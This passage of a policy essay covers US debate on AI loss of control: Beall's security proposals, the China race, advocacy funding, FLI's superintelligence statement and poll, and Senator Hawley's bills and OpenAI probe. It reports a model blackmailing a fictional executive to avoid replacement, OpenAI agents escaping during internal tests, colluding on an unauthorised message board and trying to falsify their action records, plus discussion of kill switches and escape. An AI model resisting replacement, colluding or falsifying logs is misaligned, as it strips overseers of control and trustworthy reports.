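4. Competition between developers becomes an arms race. The remedies are intelligence on foreign programmes and, eventually, a deal with the rival that both sides can verify.

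Beall gave a fuller version in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech to technologists and policymakers in Washington. He asks for early warning of foreign AGI programmes and for shutdown mechanisms that a superhuman system couldn't override. He wants funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project for research on making AI do what people intend. He calls for a "grand bargain" with China and says the government should have plans for nationalising AI development. He thinks a country afraid of losing the race might bomb data centres or assassinate researchers, and he wants the United States ready to deter such attacks.

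Officials find Beall's requests easier to act on than a general plea for caution, because agencies already test weapons, watch foreign laboratories and negotiate arms treaties. The requests also don't require anyone in Washington to share a philosophy about future generations.

The weak point is the comparison between a misaligned AI system and a hostile actor. Armies deter other states by threatening things those states value, and nobody knows what a misaligned system would value. Unlike the usual foreign enemy, a misaligned system might well come from an American company with Pentagon contracts, and export controls offer no protection against that.

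Kill switches are a further difficulty, because the original argument is that a sufficiently capable system would find a way round them. Beall accepts this, saying in the speech that no army can defeat an escaped superintelligence and no firewall can contain it. Containment plans are therefore useful mainly against weaker systems, like the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026. Anything much stronger has to be tested beforehand, and someone needs the authority to stop the project if the results are bad. Beall gave the House committee no details about who that would be.

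### The case for racing China

The obvious objection to this strategy is that national security is also the best-known argument for building AI faster. An official who comes to see superintelligence as a decisive weapon may conclude that America must have it first. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, made almost exactly that argument at Beall's hearing. He wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project because, he said, the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century.

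Retired officers make the same case. Robert Dees, who retired as a major general after 31 years in the Army, wrote *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) in response to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's model Claude. He wrote that speed and capability matter in the AI arms race, but that control, meaning the government's power to use AI without asking a company's permission, matters most. He worried that private firms had an effective veto over American weapons, and he wanted Washington to invest in powerful open-source models that the government and its allies could inspect, modify and deploy as they liked.

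Dees called it alarming that Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, and he wanted elected officials to set limits on military use of AI. But the article doesn't address the possibility that an AI system might act against the government that owns it. A model could be completely under the Pentagon's control in Dees's legal sense and still be impossible to shut down.

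Beall and Dees disagree about open models. At the House hearing, Beall asked how capable such systems would have to be before publishing them became unacceptable, since Chinese developers download them. Dees may have meant models open only to allied governments, although he doesn't say so. Either way, the two men reached conflicting policies, although both had worked in defence and both worried about China and about control.

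Beall answers those who want to race China to superintelligence by arguing that a country that builds one it can't control has won nothing. Confusing the two races, he says in his speech, "invites catastrophe". His argument would be decisive if losing control were nearly certain, but someone who puts the chance at one in twenty might prefer that risk to living under a Chinese superintelligence.

Beall's reply also assumes that loss of control is about equally likely whoever builds the system. Clark, who took the danger seriously, questioned that assumption at the same hearing. He described an experiment where his company's model tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and noted that models from every major laboratory had behaved similarly. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." On that view, evidence that AI is hard to control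 is another reason for America to win. Clark's company, Anthropic, stood to gain if America won the race, and its later record also counts against him. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Telling America to win one race and avoid the other also poses a practical problem, because both use the same chips, data centres and models. Beall's red line, AI that builds its own successors, is his most useful contribution here because it marks where the ordinary race ends. But Clark called automated AI research "a fundamental opportunity and challenge", and companies will be reluctant to stop where progress speeds up most.

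The treaty is harder still. Beall makes any deal conditional on verification, but points out in his speech that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, needs no enrichment plant and gives off no radiation. The computers it needs are already in dozens of facilities around the world. Mahnken told the House committee that the world was very far from agreeing on even basic international norms, because nobody knows how AI will develop.

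The race may also be the part of Beall's message that spreads most easily. In April 2026 he joined a House roundtable, and the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reproduces a news report of it. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, combat veteran and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction". No AI safety group had sent him. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said that he didn't think AI would kill everyone, though he wanted the government to fund safety research. From Beall, the report includes only a warning that America could lose its competitive edge. He probably said more than that, but a reader would have taken him for another China hawk.

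### Who funds the groups

Brad Carson, a former General Counsel of the Army, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for rules on AI. ARI has a clear funding tie to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records $3 million in unrestricted funding over two years, under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI.

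Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) names Coefficient Giving among its supporters on its website, along with the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals, including Carson. It also says it operates independently of its donors. An opponent could fairly call ARI EA-funded, but calling it astroturf would be wrong, because astroturf groups conceal their backers.

Beall's AI Policy Network is harder to classify. Its lobbying reports are unusually direct about superintelligence. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* summarises them as covering extreme risks to public safety from "uncontrolled superintelligence", and counts $130,000 across four filings that involved an outside lobbying firm, Skyline Capitol. In a fundraising appeal, the AI Policy Network says Beall briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence and asks for money to fill a gap in its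 2025 budget.

At least some effective altruists noticed the appeal. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the network among groups doing good work and says it is "actively looking for funding". (A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby freely and usually needn't name its donors.) The post says ARI needs money less because it already had large Open Philanthropy grants. This shows that someone invited effective altruists to pay for Beall's lobbying, but not how many did or how much they gave.

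Beall's work also helps a related charity raise money. In its own fundraising appeal, the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls on AI, cites a *New York Post* article he co-wrote on guardrails for superintelligence. The institute put its basic budget for 2026 at $3.87 million.

RAND is much older and larger, and its reputation owes nothing to effective altruism. But Bordelon's 2023 Politico article named it among the think tanks that had Horizon fellows on salaries funded by Open Philanthropy. RAND has a policy of disclosing who pays for its published research. Mitre's testimony doesn't count as published research, according to its footnotes, and it names no funder, so senators couldn't learn from it whether EA money had supported Mitre's work.

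Beall and his colleagues have sometimes faced questions about effective altruism despite his government background. In January 2024 he told VentureBeat that his company, Gladstone, took no philanthropic money. By March he had left to join the Republican consultant Brendan Steinhauser in starting what he called the first AI safety super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. When VentureBeat asked whether he would seek donations from effective altruist organisations, Beall did not rule it out, saying that he wanted to build as big a coalition as possible.

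Gladstone had just published a report on AI risk that Beall co-wrote and the State Department had commissioned for $250,000. Despite the government commission, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic whose research David Sacks later used, linked the report to doomers. She pointed out that another co-author had shown an interest in the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment popular among people worried about AI, in which a machine told to make paperclips ends up converting everything into them.

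At the House hearing in 2025, Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, noted that several senior people at Anthropic had held roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked Clark how the company managed conflicts of interest. She then asked Beall about Chinese espionage, and he thanked her for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse". Beall's Pentagon career and vocabulary may well have helped him avoid similar suspicion, but Anthropic was also a far bigger target than his small lobbying group, and Hinson may not have known who funded the group.

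### Three letters in 2026

Letters give a rough idea of how many veterans, beyond a single hearing witness, will publicly support a cause. Three letters from 2026 can be compared.

| Letter | Subject | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, to Congress | The Pentagon's threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk | Over 30, many of them former senior defence officials | Congressional oversight of the Pentagon's action |
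| 3 June, to the armed services committees | Autonomous weapons | Carson, Beall and Steinhauser | A law that reserves decisions to kill for human operators |
| 30 July, to President Trump | The break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face | 15, mostly from advocacy and research groups | An investigation with independent auditors, then rules on testing |

The March letter, Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), had by far the most senior signatories, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, three former heads of armed services departments, an admiral and a major general. They objected that the government was using a legal power meant to keep foreign adversaries out of military supplies against an American company. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully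 autonomous weapons. The signatories worried about what officials might do with AI that works as intended. Dees, who had served in the same army as some of them, was closer to the Pentagon's position, so military experience didn't determine which side people took.

Carson, Beall and Steinhauser asked Congress in June to add a rule on autonomous weapons to the annual defence bill. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argue that a human operator should approve every target, with enough time and information to exercise real judgement. Pentagon policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define the phrase, and the department can change the policy without a vote in Congress. The letter opens with a recent speech in which Vice President Vance made the same moral point, giving Republicans an easy reason to agree.

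Americans for Responsible Innovation's announcement, *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, describes the three signatories as a coalition of national security and AI leaders and introduces Carson and Beall by their former defence posts. Human oversight of weapons overlaps with loss of control, because a weapon that picks its own targets has less human supervision. But a drone whose commanders let it choose whom to kill is still acting within their orders, and a law against giving it that choice would not require any company to check whether its most advanced model could escape.

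Of the three letters, the July letter deals most directly with loss of control. In the text that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released, the signatories call the break-in a clear "warning shot" and say that frontier models can behave in ways their developers do not intend. They want rules on disclosing incidents, testing before release and overseeing the release of dangerous models. Those requests match the danger better than anything in the other two letters.

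No retired general or admiral signed the letter, and neither did Beall. Carson did, but the letter gives only his title at ARI. The other signatories include Nate Soares and a staff member of the Future of Life Institute. An official inclined to dismiss the usual advocates would have recognised several of them among the signatories.

Some very senior former officials are willing to sign letters on AI. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, both signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The July letter went out about a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and its organisers may have had no time to approach retired officers, or may never have tried. But of these three letters, only the March one attracted former defence leaders in any number. It concerned the government's treatment of a contractor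 and a Pentagon procurement power, a subject on which former service secretaries have obvious expertise.

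## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry; the rapper will.i.am; and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

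In a short preamble, FLI grants that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity. It then lists worries about superintelligence: people could become economically obsolete and lose power; they could lose freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; national security could be at risk; and humans could go extinct. Loss of control comes up again in the first condition, which requires scientists to agree that superintelligence will be controllable.

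The demand went further than the 2023 extinction statement, which named a priority but proposed no policy. It was narrower than FLI's open letter of March 2023, because it would leave companies free to build and sell ordinary AI. The letter had called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No major company paused. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, recalls that Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

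### Who signed

FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), calls the signatories a "remarkably broad coalition". (FLI's website dates the release 27 March 2026, five months after the launch it announces.) FLI didn't say what it wanted from each group, but most of its reasons are easy to guess.

| Group | Prominent signatories | What they could lend |
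|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Knowledge of the technology |
| Former officials | Mullen, Susan Rice, former Irish president Mary Robinson | Experience of judging threats and governing |
| Conservative broadcasters | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck | A hearing among Trump's supporters |
| Clergy | Evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, papal adviser Paolo Benanti | Moral authority |
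| Royals | Prince Harry and Meghan | Publicity, and a record of campaigning on online safety |
| Artists | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am | A popular audience |
| Business founders | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson | Proof that the critics weren't all hostile to technology or profit |

O'Brien describes the inclusion of the broadcasters Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to the president's political movement while Trump's own staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Some of the message reached young conservatives through the activist group Turning Point USA, which reported the call on its website.

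The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, though several had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but didn't expect them to sign. FLI quoted some of them on the statement's website anyway. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among the non-signatories quoted there, along with David Sacks, the president's AI adviser.

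No sitting member of Congress clearly signed, a serious gap for a campaign that wanted the American government to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions seven former members from both parties, and O'Brien reports that several British and European parliamentarians signed. Zvi, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, includes Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, in a list of comments by signers. But Beyer's comment refers to dangers "raised by these leading thinkers", which sounds more like praise from someone who had not signed.

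The public could also sign online. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### FLI's part and its ties

FLI organised the statement, commissioned the poll that accompanied it and handled the press. FLI's name and contact address appear openly, so calling the campaign "astroturf" would be inaccurate.

FLI does have ties to effective altruism's donors. It once received grants from Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn is one of its co-founders. It also gives money to Bengio's nonprofit LawZero and to the publisher of the news site Transformer, which covered the launch. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* disclosed the publisher's funding from FLI. Bengio's warnings are older than LawZero, but a critic could fairly point out that FLI already had ties to at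 least one signatory.

### What the poll found

The polling firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then read that, according to many researchers, the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks, and finally that proponents promise "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks".

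The firm then asked how superhuman AI should be developed, and grouped the answers:

- 30% said never.
- 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.
- 16% were "bought in", meaning that they wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
- 16% were "ambiguous".

FLI's headline figure of 64% combines the first two groups. It fairly summarizes opposition to building superhuman AI now, but the 30% wanted to go further than the statement, and the 34% were not asked about scientific consensus or public buy-in.

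The Future of Life Institute (FLI) handled another number less carefully. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", and calls this the share who support the status quo. Tegmark then told the press that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% must include everyone who was unsure, as well as the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes, many of whom might consider those processes the status quo.

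On a separate question about approaches to regulation, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. So at least 37% supported both, even though a pause would stop development rather than slow it. This suggests that people wanted caution but had no settled view about what form it should take.

FLI also reported that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. But the knowledge test awarded points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe both are likely to be worried about superhuman AI, so the test partly measured that worry, not just knowledge. People who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI were more open to unrestricted development.

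Two thirds of respondents called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and just as many said the same about systems becoming impossible to control. These answers show that people accept the loss-of-control argument when asked about it, but not that it is their main concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* cites research by the Seismic Foundation, itself an AI safety group, which found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships.

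Later polls are consistent with this. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 on wording very close to the statement's and found that 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. Four months later, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no rules. The two results are compatible if voters like a prohibition that ends once the technology is safe but dislike one that sounds permanent.

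### Could anyone enforce it?

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive and silly. In the exchange that Zvi collected, Ball argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it was technically possible, and that a global body able to prevent this would be dangerous in itself. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

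Ball particularly disliked the condition about safety. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that rejected superintelligence forever, but he didn't understand how existing research could proceed under a ban that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement. He had assumed FLI added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

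Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to apply, which seems right. An inspector can see whether a child is working in a factory, but there is no agreed test for whether a system is about to become superintelligent. One signatory who commented on Zvi's post argued that a human-level system would become superintelligent once someone gave it more hardware. If so, a useful ban would have to begin well before superintelligence and would restrict much more research than the statement suggests.

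Still, Ball was criticising a law that nobody had drafted. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement as a way for people to learn how many others share their concern before they work out plans. That is a reasonable defence of an open letter, but it gives congressional staff very little to turn into legislation, and Congress has not enacted the prohibition the statement called for.

### Different reasons for one demand

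The signatories' comments also show how much they disagree. Bengio wrote about what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to accept that people may build it one day. Moore called creating it "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". If researchers learned to control such a system, Bengio could support lifting the ban while Moore might want to keep it. Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

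Gordon-Levitt's concerns were further from the others'. He complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and earn fortunes from advertising, and said this was what companies meant by superintelligence. But a company could fix these problems and still lose control of a superintelligent machine.

FLI regards the variety as a strength. Tegmark told O'Brien that the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and had now become mainstream. He wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the American government stepped in, and people's reasons for objecting hardly matter for that purpose. Several of the new speakers, including Moore, Kim, Fry and the former National Security Council official Jon Wolfsthal, also made the central claim themselves, warning about machines that people could not control. The differences would matter more once Congress began negotiating over a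 bill, because rules on children's chatbots might satisfy some signatories and give others nothing they had asked for.

The famous names also drew attention away from the scientists. The headlines on O'Brien's article and on Transformer's both began with royals, and Gizmodo introduced the signatories as a "ragtag group". A royal's signature is not evidence about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Even among the five Nobel laureates FLI named at launch, only Hinton had won for work on AI.

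FLI put Bengio, Hinton and Russell at the top of its list, and their signatures are good evidence that serious experts are worried, though not that most experts are. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The statement deals with such disagreement by putting the burden of proof on the builders, who would have to wait until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe.

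### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI brought many of the same people together again for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published on 4 March 2026. The coalition wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to FLI's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). It contains 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies.

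Bengio, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore and Kim endorsed it. So did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The list also includes groups that campaign on loss of control, such as ControlAI and Pause AI, and hundreds of small organisations, among them Effective Altruism Estonia. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in April that no other issue had Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing, although FLI's announcement doesn't name Sanders as an endorser.

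The declaration's third principle, "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the prohibition with both conditions, but one condition is weaker. It requires consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, while the 2025 statement requires consensus that it *will* be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company rushing to build superintelligence would use it.

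The principles around it are more specific than anything in the earlier text. They require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. They also call for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. A regulator could write rules from these principles more easily than from a ban on superintelligence, and they partly answer Ball.

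Human extinction, however, no longer appears by name. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions, and of dangers to democracy, family and faith. Tegmark used the same language in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, saying that superintelligence could by definition replace every human job. FLI's announcement listed the refusal of legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives as examples of the principles.

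FLI was also taking its case to voters with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million that began in five states. Groups could endorse the declaration without committing to every line. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed in support of its "animating vision" but said some of the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. A politician could likewise praise the declaration and pass a law on labels and chatbots for children without mentioning the third principle.

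## Populist Republicans in Congress

Some Republicans in Congress wanted to restrain AI companies for populist reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. They present themselves as defenders of ordinary people against a powerful elite, in which they include the owners of large technology companies. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri whose 2021 book attacked the technology industry, has done the most to turn this hostility into AI legislation. He has no evident tie to effective altruism.

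### Hawley's case against the "tech barons"

Hawley explained his objections on 4 September 2025 in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. His main target was transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. He retold the story of Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He drew the moral that people are creatures, not gods, and that their frailty is part of their dignity. He said AI's most enthusiastic promoters look forward to people having no bodies and "liv[ing] infinitely in the cloud".

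Hawley then turned this religious objection into one about class. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early champion of transhumanism, wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite that despises everyone else, and said that farmers and construction workers, who earn their living through physical work, would have no place in that elite's future. This is the weakest part of the speech, because he named no current executive who shares Huxley's views.

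Hawley also said that every recent product of the technology industry had moved power "from us to them". He warned that self-driving vehicles would put America's 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once, and he wanted only humans to drive cars and trucks. He called protecting children "our lodestar", citing Meta documents that allowed chatbots to have sensual conversations with them. He also wanted states to remain free to regulate AI while Congress deliberated. The following June he was still making the argument about power, telling the Teamsters union that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

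In the conference speech, Hawley feared that AI would obey its owners and leave them in charge of everyone else. He did not warn that it might escape them. The two dangers are nearly opposite, but government inspectors could look for both, and Hawley asked the government to inspect all frontier systems. He wanted to know what "the tech titans plan to build". Inspection was a minor point in the speech, and the highlights in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025) omit it.

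Hawley's speech also drew interest from people worried about losing control of AI. A user reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter wrote that alliances with people like Hawley could help slow reckless AI development. The commenter conceded that Hawley might be less attuned to existential risk than a typical effective altruist.

### Marjorie Taylor Greene and the 99 to 1 vote

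The fight over state AI laws in the summer of 2025 showed how broad an alliance against the technology companies could be. In May the House had passed a budget bill with a section that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican then closely associated with President Trump, voted for it. In June she said on X that she had not known about the section and would have voted no if she had.

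Greene objected mainly that the ban violated states' rights. She added that tying the states' hands was dangerous because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. That is a reason for caution about frontier AI, but she was not claiming that people might be unable to shut a system down.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin is weak evidence of what senators believed, because even Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee failed. Blackburn, who proposed the removal, said the ban would let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. When Hawley recalled the victory in his speech, he talked about federalism and about state laws against pornography and for children's safety online.

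Groups worried about loss of control also opposed the ban, because California and New York were considering rules for frontier models. They got the result they wanted, but probably very few of the 99 senators who voted against the ban did so out of concern about loss of control. A senator who wanted to protect country singers from imitation had just as much reason to oppose it.

The coalition also soon weakened. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then Greene had fallen out with him, chiefly over the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and she left Congress in January 2026.

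### From a licence to a test

Hawley has worked on federal AI rules since the 2023 hearings at which Yoshua Bengio testified. That September, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published an outline for a law that covered much more than loss of control. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the outline's five parts as licensing by an independent body, legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. A company would have needed a licence for work on models like GPT-4 and for "high risk" uses such as face recognition, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). To get one, it would have had to test its models for possible harm before deploying them.

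Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, as Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports. The two senators introduced their testing bill on 29 September 2025. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) no longer includes a licence. It would work as follows:

- It covers developers of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Someone who takes steps to start a training run of that size counts as a developer.
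- They must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already handles secret work on nuclear weapons. If the department asks, they must hand over their code, their training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- The department runs classified tests, using teams that attack the system as skilled criminals would. Independent assessors also take part where feasible.
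- A developer that refuses to take part, or releases a system without doing so, pays at least $1 million a day.
- The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the fine as a penalty for operating without government clearance, which makes the bill sound stronger than it is. A developer must take part in testing and supply what the department requests, and it then receives a report on the risks found. The bill does not let the department block a system because of alarming results, so a company could release the model immediately after receiving the report.

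The bill lists the "adverse AI incidents" that the tests must look for, starting with loss of control. Others are use as a weapon by foreign enemies, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. The list also covers Hawley's older concerns by including serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets.

The definition of loss of control lists seven alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one of them. Some describe what Bengio fears, such as a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts attempts to shut it down. Another is behaving "contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when someone asks for 200, so the testers would have to work out which failures matter.

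The programme would also have to help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent or escape human oversight, and propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalisation. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The recommendation would have to cover licensing, among other subjects, so the licence proposed in 2023 remains an idea for officials to study.

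Hawley promoted the bill in different terms. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) presents it as a way to track dangers to national security, civil liberties and labour protections. The bill's attention to loss of control may come partly from Blumenthal, who had raised that danger at the 2023 hearing. The bill describes the danger more fully than Hawley had in public.

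The bill would still leave a gap that became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It restricts deployment, which it defines as giving people outside the company access to a system. Government testers might have examined OpenAI's model earlier, since a company's duty to take part in testing can begin with training. But they would have had no power to stop OpenAI from running the model internally, which is how the agents got out.

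The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. By May 2026 Blackburn was the bill's only Republican cosponsor, according to the bill tracker PRIA (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

### Children and chatbots

Hawley got further with bills about children. In September 2025 he demanded documents about chatbots and children from several technology companies, writing that more than 70% of American children now used AI chatbots (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Later that month he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over harmful AI as they can over other faulty products. Hawley compared such lawsuits to a parent suing the maker of a defective toy car (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin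 Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar anyone under 18 from using companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or therapy. Companies would have to check users' ages and could face criminal penalties if their products drew children into sexual conversations or pushed them towards self-harm.

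The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on 30 April 2026. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), senators first narrowed the bill by limiting age checks to companion chatbots and dropping a requirement for chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human. They also softened the ban on sexual conversations, because the earlier draft would have made it a crime just to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of having them. But they raised the maximum fine to $250,000 for each offence.

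Cruz voted for the GUARD Act even though he had introduced a competing bill that week. A software industry association wanted the committee to reject the GUARD Act, citing privacy and free speech. Hawley complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign" in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

The industry faced opposition from parents whose children had died. One of them, Megan Garcia, told the committee that a chatbot had claimed to be a psychotherapist and encouraged her 14-year-old son, who was suicidal, to "come home" to it. Superintelligence has no victims who can testify, which partly explains why the testing bill sat in Cruz's committee while the chatbot bill advanced.

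The companies presumably did not intend their chatbots to encourage suicide, so these cases illustrate how hard it is to control what a trained system does, though an age limit does not address that problem.

The bill was popular, but the committee sent it to the full Senate with no vote scheduled, and the Senate has apparently not held one since. An older bipartisan bill on children's online safety has also stalled repeatedly, as Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* points out.

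### Hawley investigates OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in changed how Hawley talked. On 9 September 2026, as chairman of the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, he sent a six-page letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He planned to investigate the break-in "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had said that week that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

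Hawley drew much of his evidence from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes Hawley calling this "autonomous collusion and subversion of human oversight". He was now making the loss-of-control claim himself, which he hadn't done in a long speech on AI a year earlier.

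Hawley considered it worse that OpenAI had known about the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. METR's assessment can't support that charge, because it did not establish when OpenAI found out. He seems to have relied on OpenAI's report, which he said omitted important details. He asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions by 1 October. OpenAI told Kapko that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

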